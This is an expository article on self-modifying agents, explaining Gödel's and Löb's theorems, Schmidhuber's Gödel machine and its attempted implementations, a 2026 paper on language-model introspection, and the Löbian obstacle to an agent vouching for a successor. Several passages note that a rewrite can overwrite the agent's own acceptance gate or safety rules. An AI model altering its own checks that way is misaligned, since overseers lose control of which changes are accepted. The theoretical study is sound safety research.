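# Formal proof, Gödelian limits and evolutionary search in self-modifying agents

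## Self-modifying agents and the limits of self-proof

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal and can change its own code while doing so. Any such change is a *rewrite*, whether it introduces a faster sorting routine or replaces the whole program. The procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite is the agent's *gate*, and the program that runs afterwards is its *successor*.

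Even a slightly modified agent can be called a "successor". Suppose an agent that plans delivery routes is considering a new planning routine. The old code decides whether to adopt it, but the new code will choose every later route, in traffic the old code never encountered. The old program is like an engineer judging somebody else's machine, and it makes little difference whether the new program will run in the same memory or on another computer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also treat self-improvement as a case of delegation in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment. They point out that the first agent decides exactly what to build, yet its successor may be far more intelligent than it is. The first agent then cannot work out its successor's moves one by one, so it has to rely on a general argument that the moves will be good.

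This problem cannot arise in older models of rational agents, which place the agent outside its environment. The agent exchanges actions and observations with the environment through fixed channels, and nothing in the environment can alter the agent's workings. A real program, however, sits in memory that it can overwrite, and so does the gate. While a bad rewrite of the route planner wastes fuel, one that damages the gate changes which rewrites are accepted from then on.

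The gate for accepting a rewrite could require a formal proof that the rewrite serves the agent's goal, as in the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It could instead require a good score on trial tasks, as in evolutionary systems, which produce many altered programs and build on those that do well. The limits of formal proof complicate this choice. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that no sufficiently strong consistent theory can prove its own consistency, and in 1955 Martin Löb proved a sharper result of the same kind. If an agent tries to prove that a successor with the same reasoning methods is trustworthy, it is in effect trying to prove its own methods trustworthy.

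Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proofs of any length, but real systems have limited memory and processing speed, as Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. We therefore need to ask whether Gödel's limits matter for a finite agent, as well as which gate an agent should use. Answering either question usefully requires stating the limits exactly.

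### Formal theories

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so precisely that a machine can check every use of them. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theory T "proves" a statement φ, written T ⊢ φ, if there exists a proof in T that ends with φ. Logicians write T ⊬ φ when no such proof exists.

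The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of its axioms fix how counting works: no number comes before 0, and different numbers have different next numbers. Others fix addition and multiplication step by step, for instance x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The rest are instances of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x)

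If 0 has a property, and the property always passes from one number to the next, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property φ that its language can express. That makes infinitely many axioms, but a short program can recognise whether a given line is one of them. A finished PA proof can therefore be checked mechanically, however hard it was to find, which is much of the appeal of a proof gate.

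A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥ (in arithmetic, for example, 0 = 1). In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language. A gate that used such a theory could find a proof in favour of any rewrite, including disastrous ones.

Consistency is not enough for a gate, though. A theory is *sound* if it proves only true statements, and a consistent theory can be unsound. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's second theorem (below). An agent that reasoned in this theory would hold a false belief about proofs and never derive a contradiction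 from it. A proof that a rewrite is safe is therefore useful only if the theory is sound about safety.

A theory is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is *decidable* if some mechanical procedure determines, for any given statement, whether the theory proves it. A complete theory is decidable because a procedure can generate its proofs one after another until the statement or its negation turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists several useful complete theories, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger showed to be complete in 1929, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. Gödel's theorems would not limit an agent that only needed to reason within one of these theories. But reasoning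 about arbitrary programs requires a way to encode a whole sequence of computing steps as a single number. These theories lack one, while the arithmetic of whole numbers with both addition and multiplication provides it.

### Coding proofs as numbers

PA is a theory of numbers, so to represent statements and proofs in it, Gödel gave each symbol a number. Suppose "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be encoded as a single number by using its terms as the exponents of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be encoded the same way. Other coding schemes also work, as long as encoding and decoding are both mechanical.

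After coding, "this list is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between two numbers, written Prf(x, y). It is an arithmetical relation like "x divides y", but much longer to write out. PA settles every particular case. It proves Prf(n, m) when n codes a proof of the formula with code m, and proves the negation when n does not. Provability can then be expressed by the formula "there is some x that codes a proof of φ". Logicians abbreviate this formula as □φ and call □ the *provability predicate*.

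T ⊢ φ is a claim about T, made from outside T, while □φ is a formula of arithmetic in the language of T that is true exactly when T proves φ. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof has a code number that T can verify by calculation. If T does not prove φ, no single calculation can show this, because there are infinitely many candidate proofs to rule out. Most of what follows depends on this asymmetry.

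The theorems below require only three facts about □, known as the provability conditions:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, placed end to end, yield a proof of ψ.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, carried out inside T.

PA satisfies all three, and so does the usual provability predicate of any stronger theory with mechanically recognisable axioms.

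### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every consistent theory T that has mechanically recognisable axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. For each such T there is a statement G with

T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G.

Gödel constructed his example, a statement G, so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, meaning that T proves G equivalent to G's own unprovability. (The diagonal lemma supplies such a statement for any arithmetical property in place of "unprovable".) Suppose T proved G. Then T would prove □G by the first provability condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and so G is true. To show that T does not prove ¬G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this stronger assumption by using a different statement.

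The theorem concerns one theory at a time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. It doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a new theory that proves G in one line but has an undecided statement of its own. For an agent with a proof gate, some good rewrite may have no proof in the gate's theory, but the theorem doesn't show how often that would happen. Gödel's G is enormously long and of no interest outside logic, but there are more natural examples. Goodstein's theorem of 1944, that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach 0, is true but not provable in PA.

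The second incompleteness theorem concerns one particular statement, ¬□⊥, which expresses that T has no proof of a contradiction. For a theory that also satisfies the provability conditions:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

This casts no doubt on PA, which Gerhard Gentzen proved consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that PA lacks. A theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove every statement, including its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that the real loss concerns what one theory can prove about another. If a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory contained in it can prove the strong theory consistent either, which ends the hope of justifying powerful methods by modest ones. Someone who believes a theory is consistent can add that belief as a new axiom,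 but the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, and the same holds if the step is repeated.

An agent would want more than consistency from its theory. It would want soundness, and here T faces a further restriction. By a theorem of Tarski's, T has no formula that defines truth for its own language, so no single statement in T expresses "everything T proves is true". The nearest substitute is a family of statements, the *soundness schema*, with one member for each φ:

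□φ → φ

In words, if T proves φ, then φ. Every member looks harmless, and if T is sound every member is true. One might expect T to prove them all. Löb showed how few of them it does prove:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that every statement implies φ. So T proves an instance of the schema exactly when it already proves the corresponding φ, which makes the assurance redundant. T also proves a version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which writers on self-modifying agents often quote.

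Goldbach's conjecture shows how odd this is. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it beyond 10¹⁸, but no one has found a proof. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that an AI model had proved a weaker variant, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the sentence seems to require no number theory, only trust in PA.

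Critch uses an example of this sort to show the danger that the conjecture might be false. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, there would be a counterexample, some even number that is not the sum of two primes, and PA could verify it by checking the finitely many possible sums. PA would then prove both the conjecture and its negation, and so be inconsistent.

The second incompleteness theorem drops out of Löb's when φ is a contradiction:

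1. Suppose T proves its own consistency: T ⊢ ¬□⊥.
2. "Not □⊥" is logically the same as "if □⊥, then ⊥", so T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥, T ⊢ ⊥, and T is inconsistent.

Agents need the instances of the schema where φ is still unproved. An agent that approves a successor because the successor acts only on proofs in T, without seeing those proofs in advance, must infer φ from "the successor will have a proof of φ". If the agent itself reasons in T, Löb's theorem blocks that inference. Demski and Garrabrant call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

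### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine, for all programs, whether they ever output a forbidden command.

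Both theorems concern all programs at once, so they do not imply that the behavior of a particular program cannot be proved. For example, PA proves that a program that prints 7 and stops does halt. Logicians use "undecidable" in two ways. A single statement is undecidable in a theory if the theory proves neither it nor its negation. A class of questions is undecidable if no single method answers all of them. A yes-or-no question about one program is never undecidable in the second sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

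A gate only has to evaluate the rewrites submitted to it, not all programs. It can reject any rewrite it cannot resolve, although this means losing some good ones. The agent can also write its successor in a style that makes the proof easy.

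## The Gödel machine and rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine has the strictest kind of proof gate, which rejects any rewrite without a proof that it is useful. The report *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, revised until 2006) describes a program that can change any part of its own code, including the gate, but only with such a proof.

The machine's software, p, consists of two programs that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing program, good or bad, such as a route planner or a learning algorithm for a robot. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making.

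The machine has a single life, which runs in numbered time steps from 1 to T, and T may be unknown. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), that holds p, the latest input, the latest output and a clock. Env(t) stands for the state of the environment. The machine's goal is a utility function u, for which Schmidhuber's usual choice is the expected total of all rewards still to come:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

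Here r(t) is the reward at step t, a number the machine receives as input, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. Other goals work too, if they can be written as a formula. For a machine meant to settle Goldbach's conjecture quickly, Schmidhuber suggests a reward of 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof or disproof.

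### What the axioms describe

The proof searcher works in a formal theory, A, which is itself part of p. Besides the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, A has axioms about:

- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next. One sample axiom states that the counter pointing to the current instruction goes up by one at each step, unless the program jumps elsewhere or the counter overflows.
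- rewards and costs, for instance that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- the environment. These axioms may describe it completely, or only give a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- the initial contents of the memory, including p.
- the utility function u.

The axioms about p can be part of p and still describe all of it, including themselves, without circularity. They can use the same method as a program that prints its own source code without containing a full copy of it. Such a program holds a template of the code with one gap, and prints the template with the template itself in the gap.

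With these axioms the searcher can reason about any program that might run on the machine, including its own search. For example, it can work out how long a subroutine will take by following the hardware axioms instruction by instruction.

### The target theorem

A candidate rewrite takes the form of a program called switchprog, which overwrites some or all of p when it runs. Whether it runs depends on a single bit, switchbit, which starts at 0. The *target theorem* compares the two values of this bit at some future time t₁:

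u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected utility if switchprog takes over at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if p keeps running, including its solver and its search for other rewrites. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably does not lower expected utility.

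One cycle from search to rewrite goes like this:

1. The searcher starts a *proof technique*, a program whose output is a proof.
2. The technique writes a candidate program in scratch memory and designates it as switchprog.
3. It builds a proof line by line. One instruction adds an axiom and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. A third reads part of the memory and adds what it finds as a dated theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555".
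4. An instruction called check() examines the last line. If this is a target theorem and there is still time before t₁, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog.
5. The program switchprog rewrites p. It can replace the solver, the searcher, the axioms or check(). Only parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input, are out of its reach.

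The check() instruction decides whether a rewrite can go ahead, and it can be simple because the proof-building instructions cannot add an invalid line. A more unusual instruction reads memory and lets the machine use what it finds in a proof. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs. The instruction first has to make sure that the bits will not change while it reads them.

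Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 if it finishes a long calculation by step 10,000, and nothing otherwise. With its present subroutine it would finish at step 13,000. At step 4,800, a proof technique has a faster subroutine ready and is searching for a proof of a target theorem with t₁ = 5,000. The hardware axioms imply that installing the new subroutine takes 500 steps and that the calculation then takes 3,000. If the machine switches at t₁, it finishes at step 8,500 and receives 1 instead of the 0 it would get with the slow subroutine.

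This does not yet prove the target theorem, because a machine that does not switch at step 5,000 continues its search and might switch to something fast at step 6,000, still meeting the deadline. The right side would then also be 1, and the strict inequality would be false. The technique therefore has to show, from the searcher's own code, that no other successful switch would come in time. The relaxed version does not require this extra work, because no course of action can earn more than 1, so switching is at least as good as any alternative.

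If the technique completes its proof only at step 5,050, check() rejects it because the theorem's date has passed, even though the theorem is true. The searcher can still prove a similar theorem with a later date, up to t₁ = 6,500. After that, the new subroutine would miss the deadline as well.

Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 pm and shops that close at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry and choose the route later. Small rewrites like this are often easier to justify than total ones. The agent also only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either value. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher may easily save more time than the change takes to install, even if the exact gain is unknown.

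### How the machine searches for proofs

Schmidhuber has the searcher try proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, because a short program can output a long proof. Trying all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Each technique w has a probability P(w) that shrinks with its length. In a language with K instructions, a technique of n instructions has probability K⁻ⁿ.

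The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, every technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ runs for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps, and then the searcher undoes its effects on the scratch memory. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step, then gets 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Short techniques get most of the running time, but every technique eventually gets as much as it needs.

If some technique w would find a proof in f steps, this search succeeds within a small multiple of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 applies this to a family of tasks of increasing difficulty k, on which w needs f(k) steps. Since P(w) does not depend on k, the search takes at most a constant times f(k). The initial searcher is "optimal" in the sense that, as tasks get harder, its running time grows no faster than that of the best technique, apart from a constant factor.

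The constant can be enormous. With two possible instructions, a technique of 100 instructions has a factor 1/P(w) of 2¹⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about forty trillion years.

Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about earlier search methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter, whose hidden constant slowdowns typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Those methods have fixed search routines, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher to remove such slowdowns if it can prove that the rewrite would do so. Its utility function can count actual running time, which makes the faster searcher more useful. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a builder should add to A at the start so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch.

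### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 assumes that the theory A is consistent and that the utility function can be written as a formula. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving the target theorem, the utility of doing so is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce a different switchprog later. This addresses the concern that the machine might be greedy, accepting the first small improvement it can prove and thereby losing a larger one.

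The argument is short:

1. The machine switches only if A proves the target theorem.
2. The right side of the target theorem is the expected utility of carrying on with p. This already includes the value of every rewrite that p would later find and make.
3. If the target theorem is true, switching now is therefore better than waiting. Had the small improvement blocked a larger one worth waiting for, the right side would have been higher and the theorem false.

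The weak point is the "if" in step 3, where Schmidhuber assumes that A is consistent and concludes that what it proves about utility is true. This does not follow in general, because a consistent theory can be unsound. The theorem needs axioms that are true of the actual hardware and environment, and a theory that is sound, at least about target theorems.

Suppose the axioms in the deadline example give the wrong execution times, and the old subroutine would actually finish at step 9,500 and the new one at step 11,500. The axioms can still be consistent and the proof valid, but the rewrite reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

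Consistency is enough in the special case where A gives a true and complete description of a deterministic machine and environment with a finite lifetime. Each side of the target theorem is then the result of a finite calculation that A can carry out. A false target theorem would contradict the calculation, so a consistent A could not prove it. But Schmidhuber also wants the machine to work in environments that nobody can describe completely, where A must contain assumptions about probabilities. He points out that such assumptions avoid some contradictions, because an event with a probability below 1 may fail to occur. But this also means that a false assumption about probabilities may never produce the contradiction that would expose it.

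Theorem 4.1 also guarantees less than the word "global" suggests. It compares switching with what the present p would go on to do, not with the best program that exists. The comparison leaves out even a much better rewrite if it has no proof in A, or none that the searcher would reach in the machine's lifetime, so a machine with a poor searcher can satisfy the theorem and still perform poorly.

### Schmidhuber's answers to objections

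By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some rewrites may be useful even though their usefulness cannot be proved in A. Schmidhuber accepts this. The machine ignores such rewrites, just as it ignores those whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber adds that humans cannot do much about a rewrite of unprovable utility either, but this overlooks the fact that programmers adopt changes every day based on tests, without proof.

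The Gödel machine can accept test evidence for a rewrite, but only if its axiom system A already contains assumptions about how well past trials predict future performance. Utility is an expected value, A contains probability theory, and the machine can use test results in its proofs. A proof technique could therefore run a new subroutine a thousand times and prove that, given the results and the environment axioms, adopting it has the higher expected utility.

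Another worry is that a harmless first rewrite might lead to a destructive second one. Schmidhuber answers that one proof covers all later rewrites, because u counts rewards until the end of the machine's life. If the first rewrite leads to a disastrous second, the expected loss lowers the left side of the target theorem. The machine therefore needs no separate procedure for judging improvements to how it improves itself, or improvements to those. It also will not adopt a bogus utility function that assigns it huge rewards, because it judges the change by its old utility function.

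This answer is right whenever the machine has a true target theorem, but it makes the theorem much harder to prove. In the deadline example, only 5,000 steps matter. A machine that will run for decades has to prove something about everything its successor will do, including rewrites the successor will accept because of proofs nobody has seen yet. The Löbian obstacle may prevent such a proof.

A provably good rewrite does not have to make the machine more capable. Schmidhuber describes an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

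### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, led the work on an implementation. He and Schmidhuber described it in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a short paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). The two researchers knew of no earlier full implementation and found the original specification hard to program. A sum of rewards over future time steps is awkward to compute, the target theorem mentions switchbit but not the program it triggers, and it is unclear how the memory should represent the environment and its probabilities.

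Their solution uses *continuations*, a device from programming languages that represents what a program is going to do next. The revised target theorem compares two continuations, starting from an expected future state s:

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler is the routine that divides time between solver and searcher, so the right side again represents continuing as usual. The function u is now recursive. It adds the expected reward in the present state to the expected utility of the next state with its continuation, and stops when nothing remains to run. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber insist that u come from the machine making the judgement and never from the state being evaluated, because otherwise a rewrite could gain approval by changing u.

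They saw two ways to find a suitable switchprog. A bottom-up searcher generates theorems until one matches the target, as in the original design. A top-down searcher starts with a promising candidate, such as a compiler optimization, and runs both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until it can show which has the higher expected utility or time runs out. The second method closely resembles testing, but the test runs inside the machine's own model of the world.

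Before the first rewrite, the searcher's only effect is to take a fixed share of the processor's time. If the share is half, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss, so Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call adding a searcher to an existing program "always harmless". They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program.

By then they had built a virtual machine, or simulated computer, for a language in which programs can inspect and change themselves. They continued the work in a 2012 chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in Wang and Goertzel's edited collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. Steunebrink reported on their progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013). The system, now called Sleight, let a running program read and alter its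 own variables and its list of pending operations. On an average desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances a second to do so. It could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine.

Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. Work was still in progress on writing down the system's own operating rules inside a program that the system runs. A proof searcher would need those rules before it could prove anything about itself. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle and did not know how existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover. Muehlhauser records that Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" about programming a Gödel machine, starting it and waiting, and was also working on a system that would grow under human supervision.

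Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a rewrite made after a proof of the target theorem. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine borrow the name but use test scores to decide which rewrites to accept. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* calls one of these, the Huxley Gödel Machine, a step towards a true Gödel machine but not yet one.

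### Language models and the introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) connects Schmidhuber's design with language models that improve themselves. It builds on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold", where a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts out able to recover a description of itself, simulate that description and use the results to change its code.

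They build such a program with Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let f be any procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), so e in effect has access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues apply this to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, has an evaluator V judge the run, and has a modifier M output new code. The theorem then yields a program that applies these three stages to itself.

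To get to the Gödel machine, Zhang and colleagues replace V with a checker that accepts only proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and M with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They prove that the resulting system makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function. This is hardly surprising, because both distinctive parts come from the Gödel machine. The proof gives another way of writing Schmidhuber's design, but it doesn't bring language models any closer to that design, because they don't come with a formal theory of their own workings or a gate that requires proofs. Zhang and colleagues also carry over Theorem 4.1, along with its inference from the consistency of A to the truth of what A proves.

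Their bolder claim, the "completeness" theorem, is that a program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications. As stated, the theorem conflicts with their own definitions. A program's next version is whatever its stored evaluator and modifier produce, so a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged never changes. The proof avoids this conflict by substituting an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible contents. It shows that some self-modifying program without a real gate could reach any given code. With a proof gate, a program can reach only the versions that pass the gate.

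Zhang and colleagues argue, without relying on this proof, that if a program can write to all of its own code, no safety rule stored there is permanently fixed, so a rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside the program. In the Gödel machine, for example, switchprog can overwrite the memory that holds the check() instruction, and only check() controls whether switchprog runs.

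The threshold itself has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite program must contain a description of itself if it can make every possible edit to its own code without outside help. They exclude cases where the hardware gives the program its code. But ordinary computers can let a program read the memory it occupies, and Schmidhuber's proof techniques rely on this. An agent might also improve for a long time without being able to make every possible edit.

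Zhang and colleagues review other people's experiments on language models, which have given mixed results. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour did. In the same year, Song and colleagues studied 21 models and found no sign that they had privileged access to their own knowledge of language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. They note that an agent built around a language model may be able to rewrite the surrounding code but not the model.

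None of this tests whether self-improvement stalls below the threshold and continues above it, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not intend the review as a test of their theory. They report that self-improvement in current systems tends to level off, but they also describe other causes. Models often fail to correct their own errors without outside feedback, and training on model-generated text can degrade later models. They say this degradation would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

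## Why an agent cannot vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

Schmidhuber's answer that one proof covers all later rewrites assumes that the machine can find such a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined that assumption in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They took what should be the easiest case, in which an agent, the parent, considers building a successor with the same goal and almost the same design. The successor may later build another of the same kind, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. They call this *tiling*.

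An agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot use its reliance on its own reasoning to prove that the same reasoning is reliable in a successor, even though that step would seem justified.

### What the parent has to prove

Suppose the agent runs a delivery van, and its goal G is that every parcel arrives by six o'clock. The parent and the successor both reason in a theory T, whose axioms describe the roads, the van and the computers. The successor follows a strict rule for all its actions, including further rewrites. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of this statement:

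φ(b): if the successor takes action b, then G is achieved.

The parent wants to prove that switching on the successor leads to G. The natural argument has four steps:

1. For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □φ(b).
2. For every action b, □φ(b) → φ(b).
3. Therefore any action the successor takes leads to G.
4. The successor will take some action, so G is achieved.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code and showing that the instruction that starts the motor never runs until the proof checker has accepted a proof. It can do this without knowing which actions will come up. Step 4 needs a separate assurance, which is sometimes easy to give. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, mentions the case where a slow brute-force method of reaching the goal already exists and the successor only has to look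 for a faster one.

Step 2 is the soundness schema applied to the statements φ(b). The parent uses it to infer "this works" from "the successor will have a proof that this works".

### Why the parent does not simulate its successor

The parent could try to avoid step 2 by running the successor's program in advance. For each situation the successor might meet, the parent would find out which action the successor takes and check the proof behind it.

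An agent cannot check in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because there are too many. A camera image of only 1,000 black or white pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹. Even if there were only a few situations, the agent would have to do all of the successor's thinking itself to check them. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor's actions in abstract terms.

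Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted the chess computer's moves against Garry Kasparov; otherwise, they could have beaten him themselves. But they had general reasons to expect good moves, based on how the program chose them.

The words "for every action b" express the principle in the four-step argument. The parent may prove things about all the successor's actions at once, but its argument may not depend on a list of what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a designer must rely on a general argument about a more intelligent successor. Here that becomes a formal requirement, and a general argument needs step 2.

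### The proof of Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on T believes step 2, but the parent has to prove it in T, because it accepts only a proof in T as a reason to act. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove about itself and "not merely what we believe" about it from outside.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese." Suppose it is true. Then its condition holds, so the Moon is made of cheese. We have shown that if the sentence is true, the Moon is made of cheese. That is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and the Moon is made of cheese.

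Löb's proof runs the same way, with "provable in T" in place of "true". For any statement φ, the diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ":

T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Now assume T proves one instance of the soundness schema, T ⊢ □φ → φ. The rest of the proof uses only ordinary logic and the three provability conditions.

1. T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
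2. T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). By the first condition, T proves that line 1 is provable.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). The second condition distributes □ over the arrow.
4. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). The second condition again, applied to the right-hand side.
5. T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. This is the third condition.
6. T ⊢ □ψ → □φ. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □ψ → φ. This follows from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
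8. T ⊢ ψ. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so ψ follows.
9. T ⊢ □ψ. By the first condition, applied to line 8.
10. T ⊢ φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 need no assumption and hold for every φ, true or false. They show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. In Curry's paradox, the step from "the sentence is true" to its content is automatic, but the step from □φ to φ requires the assumption. Line 7 uses the assumption to take that step, and the rest of the argument follows.

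Let φ be φ(b), where b is the action of driving the van into the river. If the parent could prove step 2 for b, the ten lines above would turn its proof into a proof of φ(b) in T. The successor's rule requires only such a proof, so the rule would allow b. The same holds for every other action. The parent can therefore prove step 2 only for actions that T already proves will lead to G, and for those it never needed the successor's rule as a reason.

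Adding step 2 to the parent's theory as an axiom doesn't help. The diagonal lemma allows a theory to include its own soundness schema among its axioms, but by Löb's theorem such a theory proves every statement and so is inconsistent. An agent without the schema rejects successors that are obviously fine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on this obstacle as a search for ways to reason about successors without "inconsistency or conservatism".

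The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), the derivation uses a self-referential statement such as ψ and three rules that correspond to the provability conditions. These rules also hold in S5, the most common formal logic of knowledge, where □φ means "the agent knows φ". S5 has the further axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema. If S5 also contained self-referential statements, it would imply that the agent knows everything. Logicians can avoid this by leaving such statements out of the language. An agent that reasons about programs cannot leave them out, because the arithmetic it needs for that reasoning is enough to construct them.

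### A proof in hand and a proof to come

The parent can still use a particular proof. If the successor, or anyone else, supplies a complete proof of φ(b) in T, the parent can check it line by line and will then have proved φ(b) itself. It does not need to assume that T is sound, because it never has to infer φ(b) from □φ(b).

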